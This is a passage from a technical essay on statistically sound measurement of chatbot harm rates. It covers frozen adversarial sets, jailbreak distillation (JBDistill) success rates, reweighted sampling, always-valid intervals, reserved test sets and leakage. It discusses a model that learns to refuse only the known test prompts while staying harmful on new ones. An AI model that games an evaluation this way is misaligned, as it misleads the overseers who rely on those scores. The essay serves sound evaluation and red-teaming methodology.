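where L is population harm. This is never below L, and it is far above L when the same prompts fail repeatedly. The second chatbot's score of 100% overstates its population harm a hundredfold.

For other models, the error can go in either direction. A third chatbot that always replies harmfully to a different 5% of prompts would score zero on the second chatbot's frozen failures, even though it causes five times as much harm.

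Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured similar effects on four language-understanding tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. For each of 18 models, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representations, then ran all the models on the remaining questions. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models got 80% to 90% of the full set right, but none got more than 45% right on the questions left after filtering with one of the strongest models.

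The ranking of the models depended on the filter, perhaps partly because strong filters pushed all the scores on some tests into a narrow range, where a few answers can change a rank. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

A frozen set of harmful replies can likewise collect the judge's false alarms, which may outnumber the real failures when harm is rare.

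Selecting only failures also removes the inputs that the original model handled well. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this can remove skills a task requires from the test set. *Dynabench* (2021), which collects questions written to fool current models, recommends testing on both adversarial and ordinary data.

Once developers have patched a model against the failures in a frozen set, the set mainly measures how well the patch handles those failures. Suppose the second chatbot's developers train it to refuse the 100 known prompts. It will score zero on the frozen set whether it learns to refuse only those prompts or the whole class of request. In the first case its population harm stays at about 1%, because almost every prompt in traffic is new, while in the second it falls to nearly zero. The testers could distinguish the two cases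 by giving the developers a random half of the failures and keeping the rest secret for testing. This would show whether the patch extends to other failures that the same search finds, but measuring average harm after the patch requires a fresh random sample.

### A frozen attack set built with several models

Testers can reduce the dependence on one model by searching for prompts with several models and checking the result on others. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) do this with JBDistill, the method in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started from 200 harmful goals in HarmBench and ran existing automated attacks on four small open models to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. They then selected 500 prompts according to how many of the four models each one jailbroke, and tested these on models they had not used to build the set.

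The main experiment used ten held-out models, which form 45 pairs. The table shows how often the prompts drew a harmful reply on average, how many pairs had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap, and how many of the 200 goals the prompts covered.

| Prompts | Average success rate | Pairs told apart | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, as published | 18.4% | 34 | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 95% |
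| Prompts that defeated the most development models | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 38 | 100% |
| Best prompt for each goal, then the strongest overall | 80.3% | 34 | 100% |

Attacks on the same models succeeded 18% or 82% of the time, depending on the prompts. Low harm on fixed attack prompts has not predicted low harm when attackers adapt.

Selecting the strongest 500 prompts raised the rate from 53.1% to 81.8%, with the same models and the same pool. The 81.8% describes only those prompts, whereas a random sample would at least estimate the average over the pool. The strongest prompts were also less useful for distinguishing between models, because a prompt that succeeds against nearly every model provides little information about how they differ.

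Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias that Phang and colleagues had found. Rebuilding the set without Llama or Gemma development models changed the success rates against held-out models from those families by at most 1.6 points. When they rebuilt it without the original prompts, the new ranking differed from the old one on only four of the 45 pairs. These results are good evidence that the set isn't tied to one model family, though they don't show how the development models would perform in a fair comparison.

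The paper states that attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against every held-out model, but its bias check lists a success rate of 7.0% for one of them, a variant of Llama 3. That model may be much safer, or it may fail on prompts that the four development models didn't help to find. The researchers stress that JBDistill doesn't replace red-teaming. It also doesn't measure needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

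### Weighting searched prompts back to ordinary traffic

A search can still produce an estimate of average harm if the evaluator knows how likely it was to pick each prompt. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in traffic and q(x) its probability under the search. The evaluator multiplies each harm score by the weight D(x)/q(x) and averages the results. A prompt that the search picks ten times too often then counts a tenth as much, and the weighted average is right on average:

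sum over x of q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · p(x) = sum over x of D(x) · p(x) = L.

For example, suppose a filter marks 2% of traffic as suspicious. The chatbot replies harmfully to 20% of suspicious prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, so its population harm is 0.498%. An evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, half from each group, and expects 100 harmful replies to suspicious prompts and 0.5 to ordinary ones. The unweighted rate is about 10%, or twenty times too high. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for suspicious prompts and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for ordinary ones, which gives

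(100 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 1.96) / 1,000 = 0.498%.

The standard error is 0.14 points, compared with 0.22 for 1,000 random prompts from traffic. The best split allocates about 22% of the prompts to the suspicious group and reduces the variance to a third of that from random sampling.

A search that concentrates too heavily on likely failures makes the estimate less precise. If 99% of the prompts are suspicious, only about ten are ordinary, and each of those has a weight of 98. Usually none of the ten gets a harmful reply, and the estimate is about 0.4%. About one time in a hundred, one of them does, and the estimate jumps by 9.8 percentage points. The standard error is almost 1 percentage point, twice the harm rate.

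An evaluator can keep every weight at or below 1/β by reserving a share β of the test for random prompts from traffic. With half the test reserved, the variance for a rare harm is at most about double that of random sampling, whatever prompts the search picks for the other half. Without such a reserve, the search may never reach some prompts, and no weighting can correct for the harm they cause.

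The method requires a known sampling rule. The rule may change after every reply, as long as the evaluator records the selection probabilities before each draw. A person who writes the next prompt on a hunch has no such probabilities, so the failures that person finds can't be weighted into an estimate.

Evaluators can also weight replies, rather than prompts, to estimate how often one prompt leads to a rare harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, weighted estimates from 1,000 replies agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies for most StrongREJECT requests.

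### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

An evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear can't rely on an ordinary 95% interval. Wang and colleagues note that with repeated evaluations, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches certainty.

An always-valid interval avoids the problem by holding at every moment simultaneously. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible harm rate v. The gambler starts with one dollar, and each new harm score h multiplies the money by

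1 + λ(h − v),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the score, small enough that the money can't become negative. If v is the true rate, the bets are fair. By a version of Markov's inequality for sequences, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of all the rates against which the gambler has never reached 20 dollars, so the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%. Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process.

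Suppose the gambler bets against a rate of 1% with λ = 5. A harmless reply multiplies the money by 0.95 and a harmful one by 5.95. Two harmful replies among the first three bring the total to about 34 dollars, which rules out 1%. A gambler betting as much as possible that the rate is lower would need 299 harmless replies in a row to reach 20 dollars, the same number needed in a fixed-size test with no harmful replies.

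*CELEUS* (2026) combines this idea with weighted sampling from a large pool of N prompts. The method first gives every prompt a predicted score, for example from a smaller model. It then picks prompts on which the prediction seems likely to be wrong, and for each one calculates

(scores observed so far + predictions for the remaining prompts) / N + (new score − its prediction) / (N·q),

where q is the chance of picking that prompt. The second term corrects the predictions, so the result is right on average even if they are poor. Better predictions make it less variable, and the gambler can then rule out wrong values sooner. Every remaining prompt keeps at least 40% of the chance it would have had under uniform selection, which prevents extreme weights. Leaving out the weights in the final estimate biased it by 1 to 2 points.

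The same paper reports a flaw in Cer-Eval, the earlier algorithm by Wang and colleagues that divides prompts into groups with similar scores. Their proof covers groups chosen in advance, but the algorithm forms groups using scores it has already seen. In an artificial test chosen to expose this flaw, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 5%. CELEUS's intervals missed it 2.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues observed no misses in their own experiments, but they repeated each experiment 20 times, and 20 runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

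CELEUS stopped when its interval was 5 points wide, or 2.5 points either side of the middle. The median number of prompts it had to score was:

| Benchmark | Prompts in the pool | Standard always-valid method | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

This is a saving of 54% to 62% over the standard method, which samples uniformly and uses no predictions. But an evaluator who chose the tolerance of 2.5 points beforehand would need only 2,952 random prompts by Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than CELEUS used on any of the three benchmarks. At 1.5 times the tolerance of the full test, Cer-Eval saved 30% to 40% of the prompts on MMLU and the mathematics test MATH, and about 10% on AlpacaEval, which compares written answers. A fixed random subset could again have done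 better, saving 56%, because the required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance.

Early stopping is more valuable when the evaluator has to make a decision and doesn't know how close it will be. Suppose a regulator allows a harm rate of 5%. If a chatbot's true rate is 20%, a gambler who makes the best possible bets against 5% needs about 21 prompts on average to reach 20 dollars. If the true rate is 6%, the gambler needs about 3,000. Similarly, Ling and colleagues note in their survey that comparing models with similar scores may require almost the full benchmark.

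CELEUS also saves only on scoring, because it first runs the model on the whole pool. It therefore helps when judging a reply takes more resources than generating one. The pool must also be large, because scoring more replies doesn't reduce the sampling error from drawing the pool. If the 5% failure probability is split evenly between that error and the error from scoring only some of the replies, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 prompts could never give an interval as narrow as 5 points. Finally, the guarantee assumes that developers fixed the model before anyone drew the pool. Always-valid intervals allow repeated looks at one model, but they don't cover developers changing the model after each look.

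### One model in many environments

Weighting can also give estimates for several kinds of traffic from one set of prompts. Wu and colleagues study how to estimate one model's average harm in each of m environments, such as different groups of customers, with all m estimates accurate at once.

Testing 20 environments separately, with a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, takes 1,337 prompts per environment by the union bound, or 26,740 in total. No method can do much better if the environments have nothing in common. Wu and colleagues prove this with environments that each contain a single prompt, on which the model's harm rate is slightly above or slightly below 50%. An independent coin toss decides which for each environment, so results from one give no information about another, and each needs on the order of 1/ε² tests for a tolerance of ε. Estimating only the worst environment's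 harm is no easier, because any of them could be the worst.

When environments overlap, the evaluator can draw one sample from overall traffic and reweight it for each environment. Suppose each customer group sends half of the kinds of prompt found in overall traffic, at twice the overall frequency. For each group, the prompts it sends get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. Weighted scores then lie between 0 and 2, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many prompts as for scores between 0 and 1. Covering all 20 groups takes 5,348 prompts. Covering 1,000 groups takes 8,478, compared with 2.12 million for separate tests.

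To measure overlap in general, Wu and colleagues use the χ² divergence between an environment p and the sampling distribution q:

χ²(p‖q) = the average under q of (p(x)/q(x) − 1)².

It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 in the example. The χ²-radius V is the largest divergence to any of the environments, when the evaluator chooses q to make this as small as possible. The number of prompts needed is then at most of the order of

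(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε².

The proof uses the fact that the variance of a weighted score is at most 1 + V. Since a few weights may be very large, the evaluator divides the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the blocks are large enough, each average has at most a one-in-eight chance of being off by more than ε. The median can be that far off only if about half of the block averages are, which becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of blocks grows. A union bound then extends the guarantee to all the environments. Sampling equally from every environment keeps V at or below m, so the method never needs a much larger sample than separate tests would.

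Both factors in the formula are largely unavoidable. Even when V is at most 1, some families need on the order of log m/ε² tests, however the evaluator chooses them. The dependence on V is necessary for evaluators who draw tests independently from one distribution, provided no weight is too extreme. Wu and colleagues prove the same for adaptive evaluators under a similar condition, but leave open whether that condition is needed.

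Wu and colleagues give an example of why extreme weights cause trouble. Suppose an environment matches q except for a group of prompts that makes up one in 1,000 of its traffic but one in a billion under q. Those prompts have a weight of a million and push the divergence to about 1,000, yet ignoring them would change the estimate for that environment by at most 0.1 points. An evaluator could leave them out and widen the tolerance slightly. They suggest that a truncated version of V might better reflect the sample size needed.

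The approach also works for some infinite families of environments, if a finite list comes close to every environment in the family. In one example, the environments produce strings of k independent zeros and ones, and the probability of a one can take any value. The evaluator needs on the order of √k·log(k/(εδ))/ε² tests to cover all of these environments.

These results assume that the evaluator knows every environment in advance and can calculate the probability of each prompt in each one. An attacker who adapts to the model violates these assumptions, because the attacker's prompts depend on replies the model hasn't yet given.

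### Certifying that a model never fails

An evaluator may want to establish that a model has no failures, or at most a certain number. Wu and colleagues show that black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only the model's responses, can't do this in general, even if the models are limited to simple ones.

They consider programs that take n binary digits as input and consist of a limited number of elementary logical operations. An evaluator may run T tests, choosing each in the light of earlier results, and must estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that no evaluator can do this with a success probability of two thirds for every such program if

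T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4.

In the proof, a coin toss chooses between a program that never fails and one that fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The second program is barely more complicated than the first, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. Until a test hits the block, every result is the same for both programs, so earlier results don't help the evaluator decide where to look. The chance that T tests hit the block is at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, or a quarter. If they all miss, the evaluator has to give the same answer for both programs, and that answer is off by more than M for at least one of them. The evaluator's answer is therefore off by more than M at least three eighths of the time.

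With 64-bit inputs, a billion tests can't reliably distinguish a perfect program from one with 4.6 billion failing inputs. This is consistent with the guarantees for average harm, because only about one in 4 billion possible inputs fails, which hardly affects the average if all inputs are equally likely. The failures matter when an attacker might find them by other means, such as knowing how the developers built the program.

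Some families can be certified. Suppose each program in a family has its own list of input positions and fails exactly when those positions contain an odd number of ones. A program with an empty list never fails, and every other program fails on exactly half of all inputs. A faulty program therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty random tests. This works because failures in this family can't be confined to a small part of the input space. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to transformers, though they haven't proved it. To certify a chatbot from a finite number of tests, someone would have to show that its failures can't be confined to a small part of the input space either.

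## Planning an evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot company expects to produce 200 checkpoints in a year. It wants to estimate how often the chatbot gives harmful replies about cyberattacks, medical advice and self-harm, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are within 1 percentage point of the true rates. A judge marks every reply once for each category, so one set of prompts can serve all three. The number of prompts needed depends mostly on which checkpoints the claim covers and on what the developers learn from the results.

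### Three designs for 200 checkpoints

The company could finish all 200 checkpoints before any developer sees a test result. The list of models is then fixed in advance, with 600 harm rates to estimate, and the union bound gives

n = ln(2 × 600 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 10.09 / 0.0002 ≈ 50,400 prompts.

But developers who wait a year for results can't use them to make the chatbot safer. Suppose instead that each checkpoint gets a pass or fail in each category, and later checkpoints respond to these verdicts. Each round reveals three bits, or 600 over the year, and counting the feedback histories gives

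n = (600 × ln 2 + ln(2/0.05)) / 0.0002 = 419.6 / 0.0002 ≈ 2.1 million prompts.

The company can avoid most of this work by splitting its prompts. Developers test checkpoints on a development set as often as they like, and nobody touches a reserved set until the company has chosen the model it will release. Only three harm rates then need a guarantee:

n = ln(2 × 3 / 0.05) / 0.0002 = 4.787 / 0.0002 ≈ 23,900 prompts.

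Estimates from the development set come with no statistical guarantee, so the set can be any size that developers find useful. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error at a harm rate of 5% is 0.3 percentage points.

| Design | Prompts | Replies to judge | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results until all checkpoints are finished | 50,400 | 10.1 million | All 200 |
| Three verdicts after each checkpoint | 2.1 million | 420 million | All 200 |
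| Development set of 5,000 plus reserved set | 28,900 | 1.02 million | The released model |

Every checkpoint has to answer every prompt in its test, so the designs differ even more in replies than in prompts.

The reserved set can be small because the company needs a guarantee only for the checkpoint it releases, not for the other 199. The chosen checkpoint's development score may be badly biased. If every checkpoint had a harm rate of 5% and their sampling errors were independent, the lowest of 200 development scores would be about 4.2%. This bias doesn't affect the final estimate, because the reserved prompts played no part in the choice.

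This design is less attractive for a company that releases models often. Twelve monthly releases would need twelve reserved sets of about 36,400 prompts each, or 436,000 in total. One set of 143,000 prompts would be enough for all twelve if developers learned only the three verdicts after each release, though the set would have to stay secret and representative all year.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) builds these calculations into software that automatically tests each new version of a model. For 32 models, a 1-point tolerance and 99.99% confidence, the software requires about 63,000 labelled examples if developers get no feedback and 157,000 if they see a pass or fail each time. It was tried on eight successive versions of a classifier that recognises emotions in messages. The developer wanted the last version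 accepted, but the software kept the previous one, which was more accurate on the test data.

### The claim, the prompts and the model

The evaluator should write down the claim to be tested before drawing any prompts. Kaur compares this with drug trials. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators began to require that trials be large enough and registered in advance. Wang and colleagues distinguish between estimating a model's performance and deciding whether it exceeds a threshold, and the two can require vastly different sample sizes. If the company only has to show that self-harm replies occur in less than 3% of traffic, and the true rate is 1%, about 500 prompts give it a more than 80% chance of showing this, even at the stricter confidence level required when testing three categories.

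The company next decides which inputs its claim covers. It can sample randomly from its logs to estimate harm in ordinary use, but to estimate harm under attack it needs prompts from attackers or people imitating them. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write 500 public adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime. To avoid being unfair to any one family, the experts wrote about a fifth of the prompts against each of four developers' models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) and the rest against other developers' models.

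Knight and colleagues also paired every adversarial prompt with a harmless one to measure needless refusals. Of the models they highlight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14 out of 100, but its over-refusal score was nearly 22. The company could record needless refusals as a fourth rate on the same replies, which would raise the reserved set from 23,900 prompts to 25,400.

The evaluator then has to define the family of models and what counts as one model. Kaur points out that a harm rate applies to a particular combination of model, elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model gave harmful replies to 5.33% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but to only 0.47% with the one used on claude.ai. The company should therefore freeze the system prompt,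 filters and sampling settings along with the weights, and treat any later change as a new model.

The next step is to set the tolerance. The 23,900 prompts guarantee a tolerance of 1 percentage point whatever the true rates are. If the company expects rates of 5% or less, about 3,200 prompts should be enough, provided it reports exact binomial intervals, which use the actual number of harmful replies. If a rate is higher than expected, its interval will be wider than planned but still valid. For harms much rarer than 1%, the company should instead plan to report an upper limit on the rate, based on few or no observed failures.

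### What developers learn, and who holds the reserved set

Every result that reaches the developers increases the number of prompts needed. Replacing the three verdicts per checkpoint with one overall verdict would cut that number from 2.1 million to about 717,000. Developers might accept this if they had a development set they could use to find where the problems were.

The same reasoning applies if the final model fails and the company allows itself four attempts on the reserved set. Renggli and colleagues describe a rule under which developers hear only "fail" until a model passes, and the evaluator then retires the set. Because the feedback is always the same until a model passes, only four different models are possible, and 30,900 prompts are enough for all four attempts. If the evaluator also names the failed categories, 400 different models are possible and the set needs 53,900 prompts.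 Using a fresh set for each attempt would take 123,500 prompts in total.

A safety test that most checkpoints pass can use the opposite rule and retire the set at the first failure.

Renggli and colleagues also found a way to compare successive versions with fewer examples. If a new version's predictions differ from the old one's on at most 10% of examples, the difference in accuracy varies much less from sample to sample. For 32 rounds of pass-or-fail feedback, this reduced the number of examples needed from about 642,000 to 67,000. People also had to label only the examples on which the two versions disagreed. It would be hard to reduce labeling this way for a chatbot, because its wording nearly always changes between versions and the judge has to read both replies to know whether they differ in harm.

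Somebody other than the developers should hold the reserved set. In Renggli and colleagues' system, one team supplies the test data and another submits models. If developers are not supposed to get feedback, the software sends the results to an email account they can't access. For a chatbot, the holder must also keep the prompts out of logs that developers later use for training. An outside organisation could hold the set, but it would still need access to the company's traffic to draw the prompts from it.

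Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Reading a chatbot's reply takes longer. At 30 seconds per reply, one person would need about 200 hours to judge 23,900 replies, so the company will probably use a language model as the judge and have people check some of its verdicts.

### When to draw a new set

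The company should decide beforehand which events will retire a set:

- **A spent feedback budget.** Once developers have received as much information as the calculation allowed, the next result has no guarantee. Renggli and colleagues' software counts the uses and sends an alarm.
- **A leak.** If developers or their training data may have had access to the prompts, even one later model is enough to make the set unreliable.
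- **Changed use.** A new feature, language or group of customers changes the distribution, and the old prompts no longer represent it.
- **A new model generation.** A new model isn't a problem in itself. But its developers have usually seen the last results, and its training data may contain the old prompts.

A retired set can serve as the next development set, as Renggli and colleagues suggest.

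Replacing only a few prompts does little against leakage. In 2025, Anthropic updated its single-turn tests for Claude Opus 4.1 by adding policy areas and "refreshing a small subset of prompts", which keeps the tests' coverage up to date. But suppose a model has a harm rate of 5% on new prompts and has learned to refuse every old one. If the evaluator replaces a tenth of the set, the model will score about 0.5%. Scoring the new prompts separately could reveal the problem, but the estimate would be much less precise because it would use only a tenth of the set.

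### Checking a set for wear

To find out whether a set has worn out, an evaluator can run the same model on old and fresh prompts and compare the harm rates. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power), the number of prompts needed in each set is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the true rates are 5% on the old prompts and 7% on fresh ones, the check needs 7.85 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 prompts in each set. Checking three categories with the same overall chance of a false alarm takes about 2,950 per category in each set. Detecting a 1-point gap, between 5% and 6%, takes about 8,200 even for one category. A check with 2,200 prompts can easily miss a gap that small, so finding no significant gap doesn't show that the old set is still accurate to within the company's 1-point tolerance.

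The company can run one such check without any extra scoring, because its final model already has scores on both the 5,000 development prompts and the 23,900 reserved ones. Those scores are enough to detect a gap of about 1 point in one category.

A model may behave worse on new prompts than on the old ones for several reasons. It may have trained on the old prompts, developers may have adapted to its scores on them, or the company may have picked the checkpoint that happened to do best. Users may also have started asking for different things, or somebody may have updated the judge. The evaluator can rule out a change in the judge by scoring both sets of replies with the same version. To rule out changed use, the company can draw all its prompts at the start and set some aside at random for later checks. It also needs a sample of current traffic to detect changes in use, because the prompts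 it set aside all date from the start.

As with leaked questions, a reference model that was finished before anyone used the old set helps separate the remaining causes. If the reference model has the same gap as the new model, the fresh prompts are probably harder. Comparing two gaps takes about twice as many prompts as measuring one, or about 4,400 per set in the example. But if the two models' harm scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, 2,200 per set are again enough. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) suggests monitoring changes in the data in a related way, by keeping one model fixed and running it on successive test sets.

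Even with a reference model, the comparison can't distinguish leakage from adaptive reuse. Telling them apart requires searching the training data for the prompts or tracing which results the developers used to guide their work.

### Reporting the result

With invented results, and a reserved set rounded up to 24,000 prompts, the company's report could read:

> We tested checkpoint 187 with the system prompt, filters and settings used at release. We drew 24,000 prompts, a number fixed in advance, independently at random from the opening messages of all user conversations in September 2026. The result does not cover other checkpoints, later versions, fine-tunes, deliberate attacks or later turns in a conversation. The prompts had not been used before. An outside auditor held them, and developers tested all 200 checkpoints on a separate development set. A language model served as the judge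 and scored one reply to each prompt in three categories. People rechecked every reply it flagged and 1,000 of the others, chosen at random, and found no further harm. The rates of harmful replies were 3.5% (3.2% to 3.8%) for medical advice, 2.0% (1.8% to 2.2%) for cyberattacks and 0.5% (0.4% to 0.6%) for self-harm. The ranges are exact binomial intervals with 95% confidence for all three together, and they do not include errors by the judge.

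The last sentence matters because the recheck is small. If no harm is found in 1,000 unflagged replies, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm among such replies is still about 0.3%, and adding 0.3 points to the self-harm rate would put it well outside its interval.

If the company also wants to claim that this model is safer than the previous release, it should run both on the reserved prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a statistics package for small evaluations, recommends reporting an interval for the difference.

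Anthropic's card covers several of these items. It names the final snapshot of the model, describes the two set-ups and gives a margin for each result. The test consists of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, so its 5.33% is a share of harmful requests, not of all traffic. But the section on these requests doesn't give the number of prompts or the number of earlier models tested on them, and it refers readers to a previous card for the method. It also says older models' results differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates", but doesn't list the changes.

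The margins are hard to interpret without a prompt count. If they are ordinary 95% margins for independent replies, the ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 corresponds to about 3,600 replies, and the ±0.16 points for Claude Opus 5 in the same table corresponds to about 53,000. The models may have answered different numbers of prompts, or Anthropic may have calculated the margins differently. The card does give counts for its new test of influence operations, which used 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. These 160 conversations are probably not independent.

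OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra likewise describes its inputs as challenging requests from real use and human red-teamers. On September 9, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. This helps show whether the test could have influenced training, because prompts written after training can't have influenced it. The revision also cautions that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

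Current standards offer only partial help with such reports. The US standards agency NIST took comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a second guide, warns that common ways of reporting results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for bringing published results together, records contamination only in free-text notes, which don't count towards its measure of how complete a report is. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, leaves out red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses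 harmful requests.
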